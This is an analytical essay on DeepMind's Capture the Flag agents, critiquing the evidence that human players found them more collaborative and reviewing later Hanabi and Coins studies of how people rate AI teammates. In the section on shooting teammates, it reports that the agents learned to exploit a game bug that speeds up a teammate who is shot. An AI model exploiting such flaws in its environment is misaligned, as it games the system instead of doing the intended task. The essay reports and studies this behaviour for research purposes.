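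The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as the people did, but they picked up, captured and recovered more flags. This is the best evidence in DeepMind's results that the agents' advantage went beyond quick shooting. An agent can get more flags by cooperating well, such as by covering for a teammate or arriving when the teammate needs help, but also by knowing the shortest way through the maze.

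### Two professional testers who could talk

The people in the tournament could not discuss tactics, had strangers for teammates and played for less than an hour. DeepMind removed all three restrictions in a separate study, in which two professional games testers teamed up against a fixed pair of FTW agents. The preprint thanks two people for taking part, one of whom also co-wrote the paper that introduced DeepMind Lab, the modified version of Quake used for the matches, so the pair may have known the game unusually well.

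The testers first played on a single, particularly complex map that the agents had not trained on. After six hours of practice and experiment, they could win consistently. They did this by playing exploratory games to learn which routes the agents preferred, mapping those routes, and then talking each other through captures that avoided them.

DeepMind then changed the map for every match, as in training. The testers could no longer prepare routes, and they found no strategy that won consistently. After 12 hours of practice they had won 25% of their games and drawn 6.3%, which would fit four wins and a draw in 16 games.

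The main text of the preprint reports that two professional testers with 12 hours of practice usually lost. Only the supplement reports that the same two found a reliable way to win on the fixed map. According to IEEE Spectrum's *deep mind gets software agents to work together*, the article in Science also left out this success, and DeepMind described it in a supplementary document for the press.

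Even the 25% is far better than anything the human pairs managed in the tournament. The testers may have done better because they could talk, but they also had professional experience and many hours together. DeepMind did not have them play a set of matches in silence, so it is unknown how much communication helped them, or whether the tournament's ban on talking hurt the human pairs a little or a lot.

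Play on the fixed map also revealed a weakness that the agents' ratings had not shown. An agent retains information from earlier in a match, but its policy stopped changing when training ended. The testers could work out why they had lost and try something else, while the agents kept to their usual routes. A human teammate can likewise learn an agent's habits over several matches and plan around them, but the agent can't adapt its policy to the teammate in return.

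## The survey: what was published and what its design allows

DeepMind published the tournament's win rates, flag counts and response times in detail. Jaderberg and colleagues reported the survey in only one sentence of the blog post, where they wrote that participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human participants.

The July 2018 preprint describes the same tournament in detail, including the warm-up games and the type of computer, but its description of the human evaluation does not mention a questionnaire, rating scale or ratings. In the preprint, Jaderberg and colleagues cite the mixed teams' results, not the players' opinions, as evidence that the agents can cooperate with people.

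If DeepMind published a fuller account of the survey, it is most likely in the supplement to Jaderberg and colleagues' 2019 article in Science. The gaps described below are in the blog post and the preprint. Two news reports on the Science article, The New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019) and one in IEEE Spectrum, don't mention a survey.

### What DeepMind could have asked

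The players didn't know which of their teammates were agents, so DeepMind couldn't simply ask them whether agents or people collaborated better. It could have asked players to rate their teammate after every game, then sorted the ratings by whether the teammate was an agent or a person. It could also have asked them to rate their teammates from memory at the end. Or it could have revealed at the end which teammates were agents and then asked, in which case the players knew whether they were rating an agent or a person.

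Ratings made straight after each game are the most trustworthy. After seven short matches, each with a silent teammate on an unfamiliar map, a player may remember little about the second one except whether they won. Digital Trends called the survey a "post-tournament survey", and Shacknews' *DeepMind AI agents are getting pretty good at Quake 3 Arena* also placed it after the tournament. The blog post doesn't give the timing, so the two outlets may have learned it from DeepMind or assumed it.

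The meaning of "collaborative" is also unclear. Jaderberg told The New York Times, "How you define teamwork is not something I want to tackle". Unless the questionnaire supplied a definition, each of the 40 players had to choose one. One player might give a high rating to a teammate who stays close, and another to a teammate who keeps capturing flags.

It isn't certain that players were rating their own teammates. Shacknews reported that many participants felt there was more collaboration "between the agents". Taken literally, this describes how well two agents worked with each other, which a person would see when playing against them. The wording is probably loose, but the sentence in the blog post fits either reading.

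DeepMind's sentence also doesn't show how large the difference was. On a five-point scale, for example, it would be true if agents averaged 2.4 and people averaged 2.0, although players would then have thought both were fairly poor collaborators. It would also be true if the averages were 4.6 and 3.0, which would be much more impressive.

An average can also hide what most players thought. Suppose ten players each rate one agent and one person for collaboration. Six give the agent 3 and the person 4, and the other four give the agent 5 and the person 2. The agents average 3.8 and the people 3.2, so the agents appear more collaborative even though six of the ten players rated the person higher.

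### How the claim changed in the press

The earliest reports stayed close to the blog post. On 3 July 2018, the day of the announcement, Kelleher (2018) wrote in Fortune, in *DeepMind’s AI Is Now Beating Humans at Quake*, that players had rated the agents "more collaborative teammates than other humans". Kelleher added only the word "teammates", which is the natural reading.

Other outlets reported the players' opinion as a fact about the agents. NDTV wrote that the agents "were found to" win more and be more collaborative than humans, which presents a survey answer as the same kind of finding as a match result. A subheading in Business Insider credited the AI with "more team spirit".

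MIT Technology Review reported that players considered the programs "better teammates than most people". This goes beyond DeepMind's sentence in two ways. First, a better teammate is not necessarily a more collaborative one. Second, "most people" implies that the agents outscored a majority of the human teammates, while DeepMind claimed only that they scored higher than the human participants, which could mean higher on average.

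By the time the Science article appeared in May 2019, the claim had become one about preference. In *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players*, published in New Scientist, Lu (2019) reported that people said they preferred AI teammates. Wojciech Czarnecki of DeepMind suggested to her that this might be because the agents were more goal-directed and cooperative. Since he offered cooperation as a possible reason for the preference, DeepMind may have asked about the two separately. But reporters may instead have been paraphrasing a single question about collaboration.

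PBS gave the most specific version, that most of the teammates players preferred were machines. This is evidence of a preference for machines only if that majority was larger than the machines' share of all teammates. If the draw gave each player a person, an FTW agent or a simplified agent equally often, for example, two teammates in three would be machines, and players who picked a favourite at random would pick a machine two times in three.

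Futurism's *Pwning Your Friends* reported that the AI could "outperform human teammates" even with its reactions slowed to human speed, but left out the players' opinions.

That last detail is a common mistake in the 2019 coverage, and Lu makes it too. Kelleher's article shows that DeepMind was already making the collaboration claim in July 2018. DeepMind did not announce the delayed agents until May 2019, so the original ratings were of the original agents.

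DeepMind may have surveyed players again in the later study, in which some had delayed agents as teammates. If so, the 2019 reports of a preference could be based on that survey. But neither Lu nor PBS mentions a second survey, and the blog post gives no ratings for the delayed agents.

### Random teammates and hidden identities

One strength of the tournament's design is that it assigned teammates at random. People who like machines couldn't seek out agent teammates and then rate them highly. On average, people with agent teammates and people with human teammates should also have faced similar opponents and been equally tired or practised.

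Hiding the teammates' identities was the other useful precaution, because it makes a simple bias for or against machines a less likely explanation of the result. If players had known, some might have rated a program generously because they were impressed that it could play at all, while others might have resented being paired with one.

These precautions help show that players were responding to something about how the agents played. They can't show what it was, because the agents also had better aim and won more often.

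Players may still have guessed which players were agents. The preprint describes several habits that could have given an agent away, such as tagging accurately and almost never tagging at long range. An agent could also turn at only two speeds in each direction and held each action for four game frames, so its movements may have looked jerky.

A teammate would notice some of these only when the agent was on screen, which might not be often on an indoor map, but could always check the flag count. If captures came every few seconds, a player who had done little could reasonably suspect that their teammate was a machine.

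The players may also have had clues from outside the game about who was human. A photograph in the blog post shows several people at desks during an early test tournament. If the five groups of eight also sat together, a player who tagged an opponent and heard someone groan nearby could tell that the opponent was human. Identifying a silent teammate would be harder but still possible.

However, a guess could easily be wrong. The only machines the players had certainly met were the Bot 3 opponents in the warm-up games, which are scripted and play differently from the FTW agents. Anyone who expected an agent to play like Bot 3 might have mistaken a good agent for a talented person.

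DeepMind could have tested the disguise by asking players after each game if their teammate was a person or a program. If half the teammates were agents and players guessed right about half the time, they could not tell the difference. If players rated agents higher than people regardless of what they guessed, the agents' lead would have to come from how they played. If the ratings followed the guesses instead, the survey would have measured what players thought of machines.

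Neither the blog post nor the preprint reports such a check. The preprint describes the 40 participants only as having experience with first-person video games. How DeepMind recruited them matters if they could guess, because people with ties to the company or enthusiasm for its work might have wanted its agents to do well.

### How much 40 people can show

Forty people playing seven games each could give at most 280 ratings of a teammate. These are worth less than single ratings from 280 different people, because some people are generous with every teammate and others are harsh. A standard formula estimates how many independent ratings would carry the same information about the overall average:

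$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of ratings, $m$ is the number from each person, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. If each player gave seven ratings and the correlation was 0.3, the result is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{280}{1+6\times 0.3}=100$$

The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. A correlation of 0.1 would give 175 independent ratings, and 0.6 would give about 61.

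The random draw helps when comparing agents with people. A player who rates everybody generously raises both averages, so the generosity largely cancels out in the difference between them. Suppose that ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point and that the correlation is again 0.3. If half the players had rated only agents and the other half only people, the difference between the two averages would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points. If every player had rated equal numbers of both, the margin would be about 0.2 points. Most players probably rated an unequal mixture.

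So a survey of this size could have detected a difference of half a point if DeepMind collected a rating after each game. But the margin of 0.2 is too small because it ignores how few human teammates there were. The 40 people who gave the ratings were also the human teammates being rated, and each player in a group of eight had only seven possible human teammates. One person who wandered off alone every match could receive several low ratings and lower the average for the whole group. Similarly, if DeepMind entered only one or two of its 30 trained agents, the ratings describe those agents and not the whole population.

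A single question at the end would leave far more doubt, because it would yield at most 40 answers. If 26 players named an agent as their most collaborative teammate and 14 named a person, the 95% confidence interval for the agents' share would run from about 50% to 78%, so even a lead that large wouldn't quite rule out an even split.

### Missing comparisons with other machines

Players compared the agents with people, but a comparison with simpler programs would show more about whether learning to play in a team explained the agents' ratings. According to the preprint, players met Quake's scripted bots only as warm-up opponents. If DeepMind had also included Bot 4 among the possible teammates in the tournament, players could have rated a program of roughly average human strength that had never learned to cooperate. If they had rated it above people too, that would show that a program could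 earn a high rating without what the FTW agents had learned about teamwork, and that players might simply like a teammate who always goes for the flag.

DeepMind had one such comparison available. The tournament included simplified agents without the fast and slow networks, and players had these as teammates without knowing it. The full agents had done much better in fetch, the version with no opponents. If players rated both kinds about equally, they either didn't notice or didn't value whatever made the full agents better. If they rated the full agents clearly higher, that would be some evidence that they were responding to play made possible by the more sophisticated design. The blog post gives a result only for the full agents.

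### Silent human teammates

The human teammates in the survey played under unusual conditions. They could not speak, got a newly drawn partner for each match, and had 35 minutes of tournament play in total. Some people in a group of eight may have known each other, but that would have helped them very little, because two friends on the same team would not have known they were playing together.

These conditions suited the agents, which had trained without messages and with a newly drawn teammate in every match. People who regularly play team games are used to agreeing who will attack, warning each other about opponents and learning a partner's habits. Here the rules prevented them from agreeing roles or giving warnings, and partners changed too often for them to learn each other's habits.

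A person who is normally an excellent teammate could therefore have seemed uncooperative. If she stayed behind to defend the base, she could not tell her partner why, and he might see only that she had not come with him.

The ban on talking may also have spared some people a low rating, since strangers in online games can be rude or bossy. It is hard to know which effect was larger. Either way, the result compares the agents with silent, newly matched people, so it can't be extended to human teams that have practised together, as the two professional testers had. To find out whether players would rate an agent above a partner they knew well, DeepMind would have had to let established pairs play as they normally do, then give each player an agent as a teammate and ask the same questions about both partners.

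## How the agents behaved as teammates, and why they may have seemed collaborative

The ratings don't show what the players were responding to, but DeepMind also published records of how the agents played. Most come from matches where two copies of the same agent faced two Bot 3s, so they show how the agents behaved with each other rather than with people.

### Sorting play into two-second clips

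Jaderberg and colleagues cut the recorded matches into two-second clips, each 30 agent steps long, and described each step with 56 yes-or-no features from the game's own data. Some features give a player's location, such as whether it is in its home base or close to a flag. Others cover whether its teammate is in view, who holds each flag and whether anyone has just tagged an opponent.

A neural network compressed each clip's 1,680 values to 128 numbers, and a statistical procedure then sorted the clips into 32 clusters of similar play. The method, which follows earlier work on mice, doesn't need a list of behaviours to look for. Many of the clusters were recognisable behaviours, including crossing empty rooms, defending the home base and following a teammate.

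A name like "following" implies that a player is there because of its teammate, but the features show only that the two are close together or in view. Two players who leave their base by the same corridor could produce a similar clip without either following the other.

Three of the clusters changed in ways that matter for teamwork. Camping in the opponents' base appeared early in training. Following a teammate became very common around the middle and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more frequent again towards the end, while the internal reward's penalty for a capture by the opponents also grew.

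Following a teammate is useful in Capture the Flag because, if an opponent tags the flag carrier, a teammate close behind can pick up the dropped flag and carry on. But following also leaves both players away from their own base, with neither waiting for the next flag. It makes sense that stronger agents would follow less, and Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the decline to agents learning to complement each other.

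The published frequencies can't confirm that teammates complemented each other, because they count each player's behaviour separately. Suppose two agents each spend 30% of their time defending. If they choose independently, exactly one of them is defending 42% of the time, and both are defending 9% of the time. If each avoids defending when the other already is, they might both defend only 1% of the time, and exactly one would be defending 58% of the time. The second pair divides the work better, but a chart of individual behaviour would show 30% for all four agents. To measure complementary play, DeepMind would have to count what both teammates were doing at the same moment.

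### Taking turns with the flag

The New York Times gave a better example of complementary play, reporting that the agents learned to race towards the opponents' base when a teammate was about to capture a flag, ready to take the next one.

This timing is particularly valuable in fetch, the variant with no opponents. Let $T$ be the number of seconds it takes to run from one base to the other. Two players who run side by side need $T$ seconds to reach the flag and $T$ to bring it home. If one waits at the far base while the other carries, they can take turns and score every $T$ seconds. Over a five-minute match, that gives

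$$\text{running together: }\frac{300}{2T}\text{ flags}\qquad\text{taking turns: }\frac{300}{T}\text{ flags}$$

If the bases are ten seconds apart, the first pair scores 15 flags and the second scores 30. No pair can score faster than one flag every $T$ seconds, because a player has to carry each flag back to base. Coordination can therefore at most double the score at a given running speed.

In fetch, the FTW agents captured 37 flags per match, 2.6 times the scripted bots' 14. Coordination can't explain the whole difference, so the agents must also have travelled more efficiently or wasted less time. The bots can read the map directly and shouldn't get lost, but their scripts were written for matches with opponents and may have made them do things that are useless in fetch, such as guarding a base that nobody will attack.

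The comparison with simplified agents, which scored 23, is more informative. Adding the fast and slow networks multiplied the score by 1.6, and taking turns could explain the whole increase. Jaderberg and colleagues reported that the full agent learned a coordination strategy in the mazes that the simpler versions did not, and that it therefore captured flags more efficiently. Their evidence is a set of maps showing where agents spent the second half of several matches. They don't report how often the two agents took turns. An FTW agent trained only on fetch scored 44, so the agents trained on the full game still had some room to improve.

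Among the agents that DeepMind compared, only those with the fast and slow networks camped in the opponents' base. While waiting there for a flag to appear, an agent gives up whatever it could earn elsewhere. The slow network may have helped it keep waiting.

### A neuron that tracked the teammate's flag

To take turns, an agent needs information about whether its teammate has the flag. Jaderberg and colleagues looked for this information in the agent's network. They recorded 100 matches against Bot 3 and searched for single neurons whose activity, split at one cut-off value, matched a fact about the game in more than 97% of steps. One neuron was active when the teammate held the opponents' flag and inactive otherwise.

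The information was present in the network after about 45,000 training games, spread over many neurons. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron represented it. The agents learned useful facts about flags before they learned about their teammate's situation. The training did not explicitly require them to represent either.

The neuron doesn't show that the agent understood what its teammate intended. On a team of two, when the display shows that the opponents' flag has been taken, an agent that isn't carrying it can tell that its teammate is. In one example, a related neuron, which tracked whether an opponent held a flag, responded first to the opponents on screen and then, after the carrier was tagged, to the display. A human player who wasn't talking to their teammate would use the same clues.

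The display looks the same whether the teammate carrying the flag is a person or an agent, so this piece of teamwork should carry over to a human partner. It is less certain how the agent uses the information, because the preprint describes no test in which the researchers switched the neuron off to see whether the agent stopped waiting for the next flag or covering the carrier.

### Human play resembled the agents halfway through training

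Jaderberg and colleagues also sorted human play into the 32 clusters and compared it with the agents' play at different stages of training. For each player type, they worked out the share of time that each behaviour took up. They then measured the difference between two sets of shares, $p$ and $q$, with the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p,q)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

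The distance is 0 when two players divide their time identically and 1 when they have no behaviour in common. Human play was closest to that of FTW agents that had played 200,000 training games, fewer than half the final agents' 450,000.

By 200,000 games, the agents had passed the rating of strong human players. Over the next 250,000 games, they improved further but became less like people. They mostly stopped following teammates in the later part of training, so following may be one of the habits that the earlier agents shared with people. The overall distance between agent and human behaviour can't establish this, because it combines all 32 behaviours in one number. The preprint also doesn't report that distance, so even the closest match could be a poor one.

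If the tournament used fully trained agents, as seems likely, people were playing with teammates whose habits differed from their own. They still rated the agents as more collaborative than other human players, so the agents probably didn't earn those ratings by playing like humans.

### Shooting a teammate to help them

The agents' habit of shooting teammates in the back could have annoyed a human partner. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Is Learning Teamwork by Dominating in Multiplayer Video Games*, which draws on a report in Science by Edd Gent, describes how the agents learned to exploit a bug that gave a teammate a burst of speed when shot this way.

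When both teammates were agents, the one that was shot got to the flag sooner and lost no reward, because none of the 13 events in the internal reward covers a hit from a teammate. Both agents also had plenty of time in training to learn what the shot did.

A person in the tournament had no such experience. A silent teammate would suddenly shoot them from behind, and they might reasonably take it for bad aim or hostility. The push could also send them past a turn they meant to take. Someone who knew Quake well might work out what was happening, since its players have long used the force of their weapons to move faster, and the scripted bots have a setting for weapon jumping. But even a player who understood the trick could dislike having it done to them without warning.

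Smithsonian magazine doesn't report whether the agents did this to human teammates in the tournament. The behaviour clusters wouldn't show it either, because the 56 features include tags on opponents but not shots at teammates. If the agents often did it, their high ratings are more surprising, and players must have either benefited from the boost or forgiven the shots. Either way, the trick is a good example of how an action can help a teammate while making the player who does it seem less cooperative.

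### Whether this is teamwork

Mark Riedl objected in The New York Times in May 2019 that the agents merely respond to the game. The article adds that the result looks like collaboration because each agent understands the game so completely.

In the same article, Max Jaderberg gave base camping as an example of teamwork. He said an agent that waits in the opponents' base for the flag to appear can do so only "if it is relying on its teammates".

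He is right that the tactic depends on a teammate. The flag stand is usually empty because the teammate has taken the flag, and waiting beside it helps when the teammate scores. But relying on a teammate is not enough for teamwork. Jaderberg told Lu that when DeepMind trained agents in fixed pairs, one could become a "freeloader" that sat in a corner and relied completely on its teammate. To prevent this, DeepMind paired agents at random. The base camper differs from the freeloader because it gives the team a quick start on the next flag.

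Riedl's objection has the opposite problem, because a teammate's actions are part of what is happening in the game, so an agent can respond to both at the same time. Most people would call it teamwork when a person sees that their partner has the flag and silently moves to cover the route home, even though that person is also responding to what they observe.

It matters more whether the agent would act differently with a different teammate. DeepMind could have tested this by having a teammate pick up the opponents' flag, carry it halfway home and stop. An agent with a fixed routine would keep waiting beside the empty stand, while one that was adapting to its partner would eventually leave, perhaps to clear the route or defend the home base. Wojciech Czarnecki told The New York Times that the agents "can adapt to teammates with arbitrary skills", so by his account the agent would leave. The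 behaviour records can't confirm his claim, because both teammates in those matches had the same policy and skill.

Pairing agents with people would have been a natural version of this test. An agent camping in the opponents' base rarely waits long when its teammate is another FTW agent. A person takes longer to carry the flag home, and may never get there against good opponents. Waiting is then a worse use of the agent's time, and an agent that didn't adjust would be less useful to people than to other agents. The blog post's only chart of agents on teams with people counts the delayed agents' flags and tags, and doesn't show when or where they waited.

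Riedl also told the newspaper that strategy and coordination in Quake are simple. This is a fair limit on the result, because two silent players can manage with a few roles and a flag display, whereas many tasks that people share require talking. Still, the agents' play in fetch and their timing around captures suggest that they were coordinating in this game, at least with each other.

### What the players may have been rating

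Even if the agents were good teammates, the people who played with them may have rated them highly for other reasons, such as enjoying winning, admiring a skilled player, noticing that the agent's role fitted their own, or valuing a teammate who never stopped working towards the team's goal. These reasons can all apply at once, but each would produce a different pattern in the ratings.

#### Winning

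People may judge a teammate more favourably after a win, whatever the teammate did. This is called an outcome effect. It would favour the agents because people won more often with them, and the Elo formula gives an idea of how much. The calculation needs several assumptions:

- Every person is rated 1,050 and every agent 1,600, the rounded PCGamesN figures.
- Each opponent is equally likely to be a person or an FTW agent, independently of the other opponent. The simplified agents are left out.
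- A team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, with nothing added for teamwork.
- A win adds one point to the rating a player gives their teammate, on a five-point scale. This number is invented.

The first three assumptions give a person these chances of winning:

| Opponents | Share of games | With a human teammate | With an agent teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 25% | 50% | 96% |
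| One person and one agent | 50% | 4% | 50% |
| Two agents | 25% | 0.2% | 4% |
| All games | 100% | 15% | 50% |

The average for a human teammate is

$$0.25\times 0.50+0.50\times 0.04+0.25\times 0.002\approx 0.15$$

and the same sum for an agent teammate gives 0.50. If a win adds one point, the agents' average rating is higher by

$$1\times(0.50-0.15)=0.35\text{ points}$$

even though, by assumption, they cooperate no better than people do.

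The size of the agents' lead depends on the assumptions, but no single assumption accounts for all of it. If the opponents were always either two people or two agents, people would win 25% of games with a human teammate and 50% with an agent, and the lead would shrink to 0.25 points. A strong player rated 1,300 among average people would win about 28% of games with a human teammate and 69% with an agent, and the lead would grow to 0.41 points. If a win had half the assumed effect, the lead would also be half as large.

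With 40 people giving a rating after every game, the margin of error might be as small as 0.2 points, so a difference of 0.35 could look like a clear preference for agents. DeepMind's statement about the survey would then be true even if the players had noticed nothing about how the agents cooperated.

If winning explains the ratings, agents and people should be rated about the same in games where they gave their partner the same chance of winning. In the table, each side has an even chance when two people play two people and when one mixed team plays another. Comparing the ratings from those games would remove most of the effect of winning or losing on the ratings.

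It would also leave few ratings to compare. If the tournament's 280 possible ratings were split evenly between human and agent teammates, about 35 ratings of humans and 70 of agents would come from these even games. With a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error for the difference between the two averages would be at least 0.4 points.

DeepMind could use more of the data by comparing all the games people won with an agent to all those they won with another person. But under the same assumptions, 86% of the wins with a human teammate come against two people, compared with 48% of the wins with an agent, so players would be remembering quite different matches. The comparison could also hide some real cooperation, because a teammate who cooperates well helps win games.

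#### Individual skill

Players may have given high ratings to any teammate who played well, even when the team lost. An average person paired with an agent loses to two agents about 96% of the time, but can still see their teammate tagging opponents and capturing flags. If skill explains the ratings, agents should receive high ratings even in those defeats, and a strong human teammate should be rated nearly as highly as an agent.

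DeepMind could test this with its match records, which included counts of each player's captures, pickups and tags. It could check whether the ratings followed those counts and whether agents were still rated higher than people with similar ones.

The agents' skill might also have lowered their ratings for collaboration. A teammate who takes every flag before their partner can reach it leaves the partner with little to do. Some players would enjoy the easy win and others would feel left out, but an average rating wouldn't show that disagreement.

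#### Complementary roles

The explanation closest to DeepMind's claim is that agents did whatever their partner wasn't doing. If players noticed and valued this, the same agent should get higher ratings in games where it defended while its partner attacked than in games where both attacked, even if it played equally well in both.

To find out, DeepMind would need the two teammates' positions throughout each match. It could then measure how often exactly one of them was defending and compare this with how often it would happen if each chose independently, as in the example of the two agents that each defend 30% of the time. If ratings rose with this measure, after allowing for the result and each player's skill, that would be good evidence that people recognised complementary play.

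Human players may have seen little of an agent's complementary play, though a person attacking the opponents' base might infer that an agent was defending because their own flag stayed safe. Complementary play could therefore help a team win without directly improving the agent's rating, and its benefit would then be part of the outcome effect.

#### Steady pursuit of the goal

Czarnecki suggested to Lu that the AI teammates may have been more goal-directed and cooperative. A player can be goal-directed without being cooperative. It can head for the flag all match while ignoring its partner, and may still look committed to the team.

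The agents' steadiness is unsurprising, since their internal rewards came only from flags and tags, and their design discouraged abrupt changes of direction. People in an unfamiliar maze get lost, stop to look around, or chase an opponent because it's fun. A silent partner can't tell whether someone standing still is guarding a corridor or is lost.

Steadiness could also help the person cooperate. If an agent always goes for the flag, its human partner can safely stay behind to defend. The team then divides the work well because the person has adapted to the agent, but the person might credit the agent.

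If the agents' focus on the objective explains their ratings, players should also like a less skilled teammate who keeps to the objective, even after a loss, and should give higher ratings to human teammates who wander less. Researchers could test this by measuring how much of the match each teammate spent approaching, carrying or defending a flag rather than wandering.

### Separating the explanations

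The final agents won more than people did, aimed better and probably wandered less. These qualities went together so closely that 280 ratings aren't enough to tell reliably which of them mattered.

DeepMind could have changed one thing at a time to test why the agents seemed collaborative. It had already saved copies of the FTW agents throughout training, including some from about 100,000 games into training, when their rating matched an average person's. People paired with one of those agents would win about as often as they did with each other. If they still rated the agent as more collaborative than human teammates, neither winning nor greater overall skill would be a good explanation.

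Another useful comparison would be with agents from the middle of training, which followed their teammates much more than the final agents did. If people rated them as more collaborative despite winning less often with them, staying in view probably matters more to a human partner than covering the rest of the map. A higher rating for the final agents would be harder to interpret, because they were also stronger players.

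To test whether people value a partner that adapts to them, researchers need agents of similar ability that adapt to different degrees. *Human–AI collaboration* comes closer to this design. It used five agents that differed in how, and how much, they adapted to a person's actions. Participants played with some of these agents and evaluated them, so the researchers could compare people's preferences with how well each team did.

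## Later experiments in which people rated AI teammates

Later researchers recorded both results and opinions for each AI partner, which helped to separate these explanations. In two of their experiments, people strongly preferred one AI partner even though they were no more successful with it than with the alternative.

### Equal scores in Hanabi, but a clear favourite

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with two different AI agents. The players try to build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token on a hint, which points out every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. The team starts with eight hint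 tokens and gets one back for each discard. Three wrongly played cards end the game. Both players receive the same score, up to 25, so Hanabi is a common-payoff game.

One agent, SmartBot, follows rules that a programmer wrote, including conventions common among human players. The second, Other-Play, was trained by reinforcement learning for zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a new partner without practicing together first. Siu and colleagues therefore expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

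Each person played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. After every game they rated statements such as "The agent and I have good teamwork" from 1 to 7, and at the end they compared the two agents directly.

The scores did not differ detectably between SmartBot and Other-Play (p = 0.709), but in the final comparison people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. They rated the two agents about equally only on mental effort. Some participants found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up trying to work with it.

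A sample of 29 people is too small to establish that the two agents score exactly alike, but some participants' preferences are hard to explain by their scores. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play. Over three games with each agent, they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

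People tended to rate the team's play and how the game went more highly when the score was higher, but the correlations were only about 0.28, so the score accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in those ratings. The score did not correlate significantly with ratings of the agent's own play. The outcome seems to have affected people's view of the game more than their view of the agent.

The 19 people who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the ten novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner makes harder. DeepMind's blog post doesn't report strong and average players' ratings separately.

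### Hints that mean something else

Hanabi players don't get enough hints to spell out every card. In a perfect two-player game, the team plays 25 cards and can discard at most 17. That allows at most 30 hints: eight at the start, 17 from discards and five from completing the piles. Naming the colour and number of 25 cards one at a time would take 50. A single hint can cover several cards, but players still need conventions that give hints extra meaning.

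In Hanabi, agents that train together develop private habits that make them play very badly with agents trained separately. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learned agents from separate training runs scored only slightly more than zero when they played together. Other-Play was designed to prevent such private codes but only partly succeeded, as some versions of the agent still used a colour hint to tell the partner to discard their fifth card.

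Suppose Ana's partner is one of these agents and holds a red 2 that the team needs. Ana points out its red card, meaning "play this one", but the agent discards its fifth card instead. To Ana, the agent seems to have ignored her and thrown away a card for no reason. One participant made a similar complaint about Other-Play: "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Siu and colleagues don't trace that complaint to this convention, but a mismatch of this kind would explain it.

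Other-Play's training also assumes that the agent's partner has prepared for unfamiliar teammates in the same way. People usually agree on conventions before a game of Hanabi and discuss what went wrong afterwards. The experiment prevented both, much as the ban on talking did in DeepMind's tournament.

Capture the Flag depends less than Hanabi on reading a partner's intentions. A player can see the room they are in, check the flag display, and carry a flag home without knowing what their teammate is planning. If one player misjudges the other's plan, both may end up defending for a while, whereas a Hanabi player who misreads a hint can play the wrong card and bring the game closer to its end. Private habits that would ruin a Hanabi team might therefore be only a little odd in Capture the Flag, which is one reason people could dislike Other-Play and still like the FTW agents.

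### What predicts liking in a larger Hanabi study

For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), Siu, Peña and colleagues returned to Hanabi with 241 people and eight agents. They looked for measurements, taken without human players, that would predict which agents people liked.

The final score of the human and agent together only weakly predicted people's opinions of the agent. This is surprising because the eight agents differed so much in ability. One picked legal moves at random, and another averaged more than 24 points when playing with a copy of itself.

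Other measurements did better, including how varied an agent's actions were, how well it played with other AI agents, and how often it made plainly good or bad moves. A plainly bad move is discarding a card the agent already knows it could play, or playing one it knows won't fit. A human partner can spot such a mistake at once, even if the team recovers and finishes with a good score. Siu and colleagues conclude that training should reward good results and also discourage actions that people may see as irrational.

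How well a particular agent plays with other agents still doesn't reliably predict whether people will like it as a teammate. When the researchers paired every agent with every other for 125 games, Other-Play averaged 16.4 points with unfamiliar partners and SmartBot 10.4. Someone choosing a teammate for people by these scores would have picked Other-Play, which the participants in 2021 disliked. Part of its lead probably comes from the choice of partners, since many of them had learned by methods similar to its own.

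Both of these studies asked people to compare AI partners with one another, whereas DeepMind compared agents with people. Scores give a rough idea of how well human partners do. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that pairs of people on one Hanabi website average 17 points. Other-Play had averaged 15.8 with people in an earlier, small test. The human average is uncertain because, as *The Hanabi Challenge* points out, online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. It also doesn't measure whether those players liked their partners.

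A newer Hanabi experiment did include human partners. Its 94 participants played two rounds each with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used this experiment and two other studies to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems and how people perceive working as a team. Specific questions like these would have made it clearer what DeepMind's players meant by "collaborative".

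### Warmth and competence in a game with conflicting interests

People judge one another largely on warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can achieve what they intend). McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, tested whether these judgements also explain which AI partners people prefer.

They used a game called Coins, in which two players of different colours walk around a small room collecting coins. Under the standard rules, a player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Both do best when each takes only coins of their own colour, but a player can always gain a point by taking the nearest coin.

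The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two agents to maximize only their own reward and two to maximize their partner's as well. One agent of each kind played normally, while the other had a "trembling hand" that replaced about half its chosen actions and made it clumsier. Participants rated each agent from 1 to 5 on how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" it was. The researchers combined the first two ratings into a measure of warmth and the last two into a measure of competence.

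In the first study, 101 people played 12 one-minute games and stated after every two games which partner they preferred. The second study repeated this with 99 people and added 2 points to every payoff, so that nobody could lose points. In the third, 301 people each played one game with a single agent, rated it, and then chose whether to play the next game with the same agent or alone. This choice is better evidence of preference than a survey answer, because it determined how people played the next game and their points earned them money.

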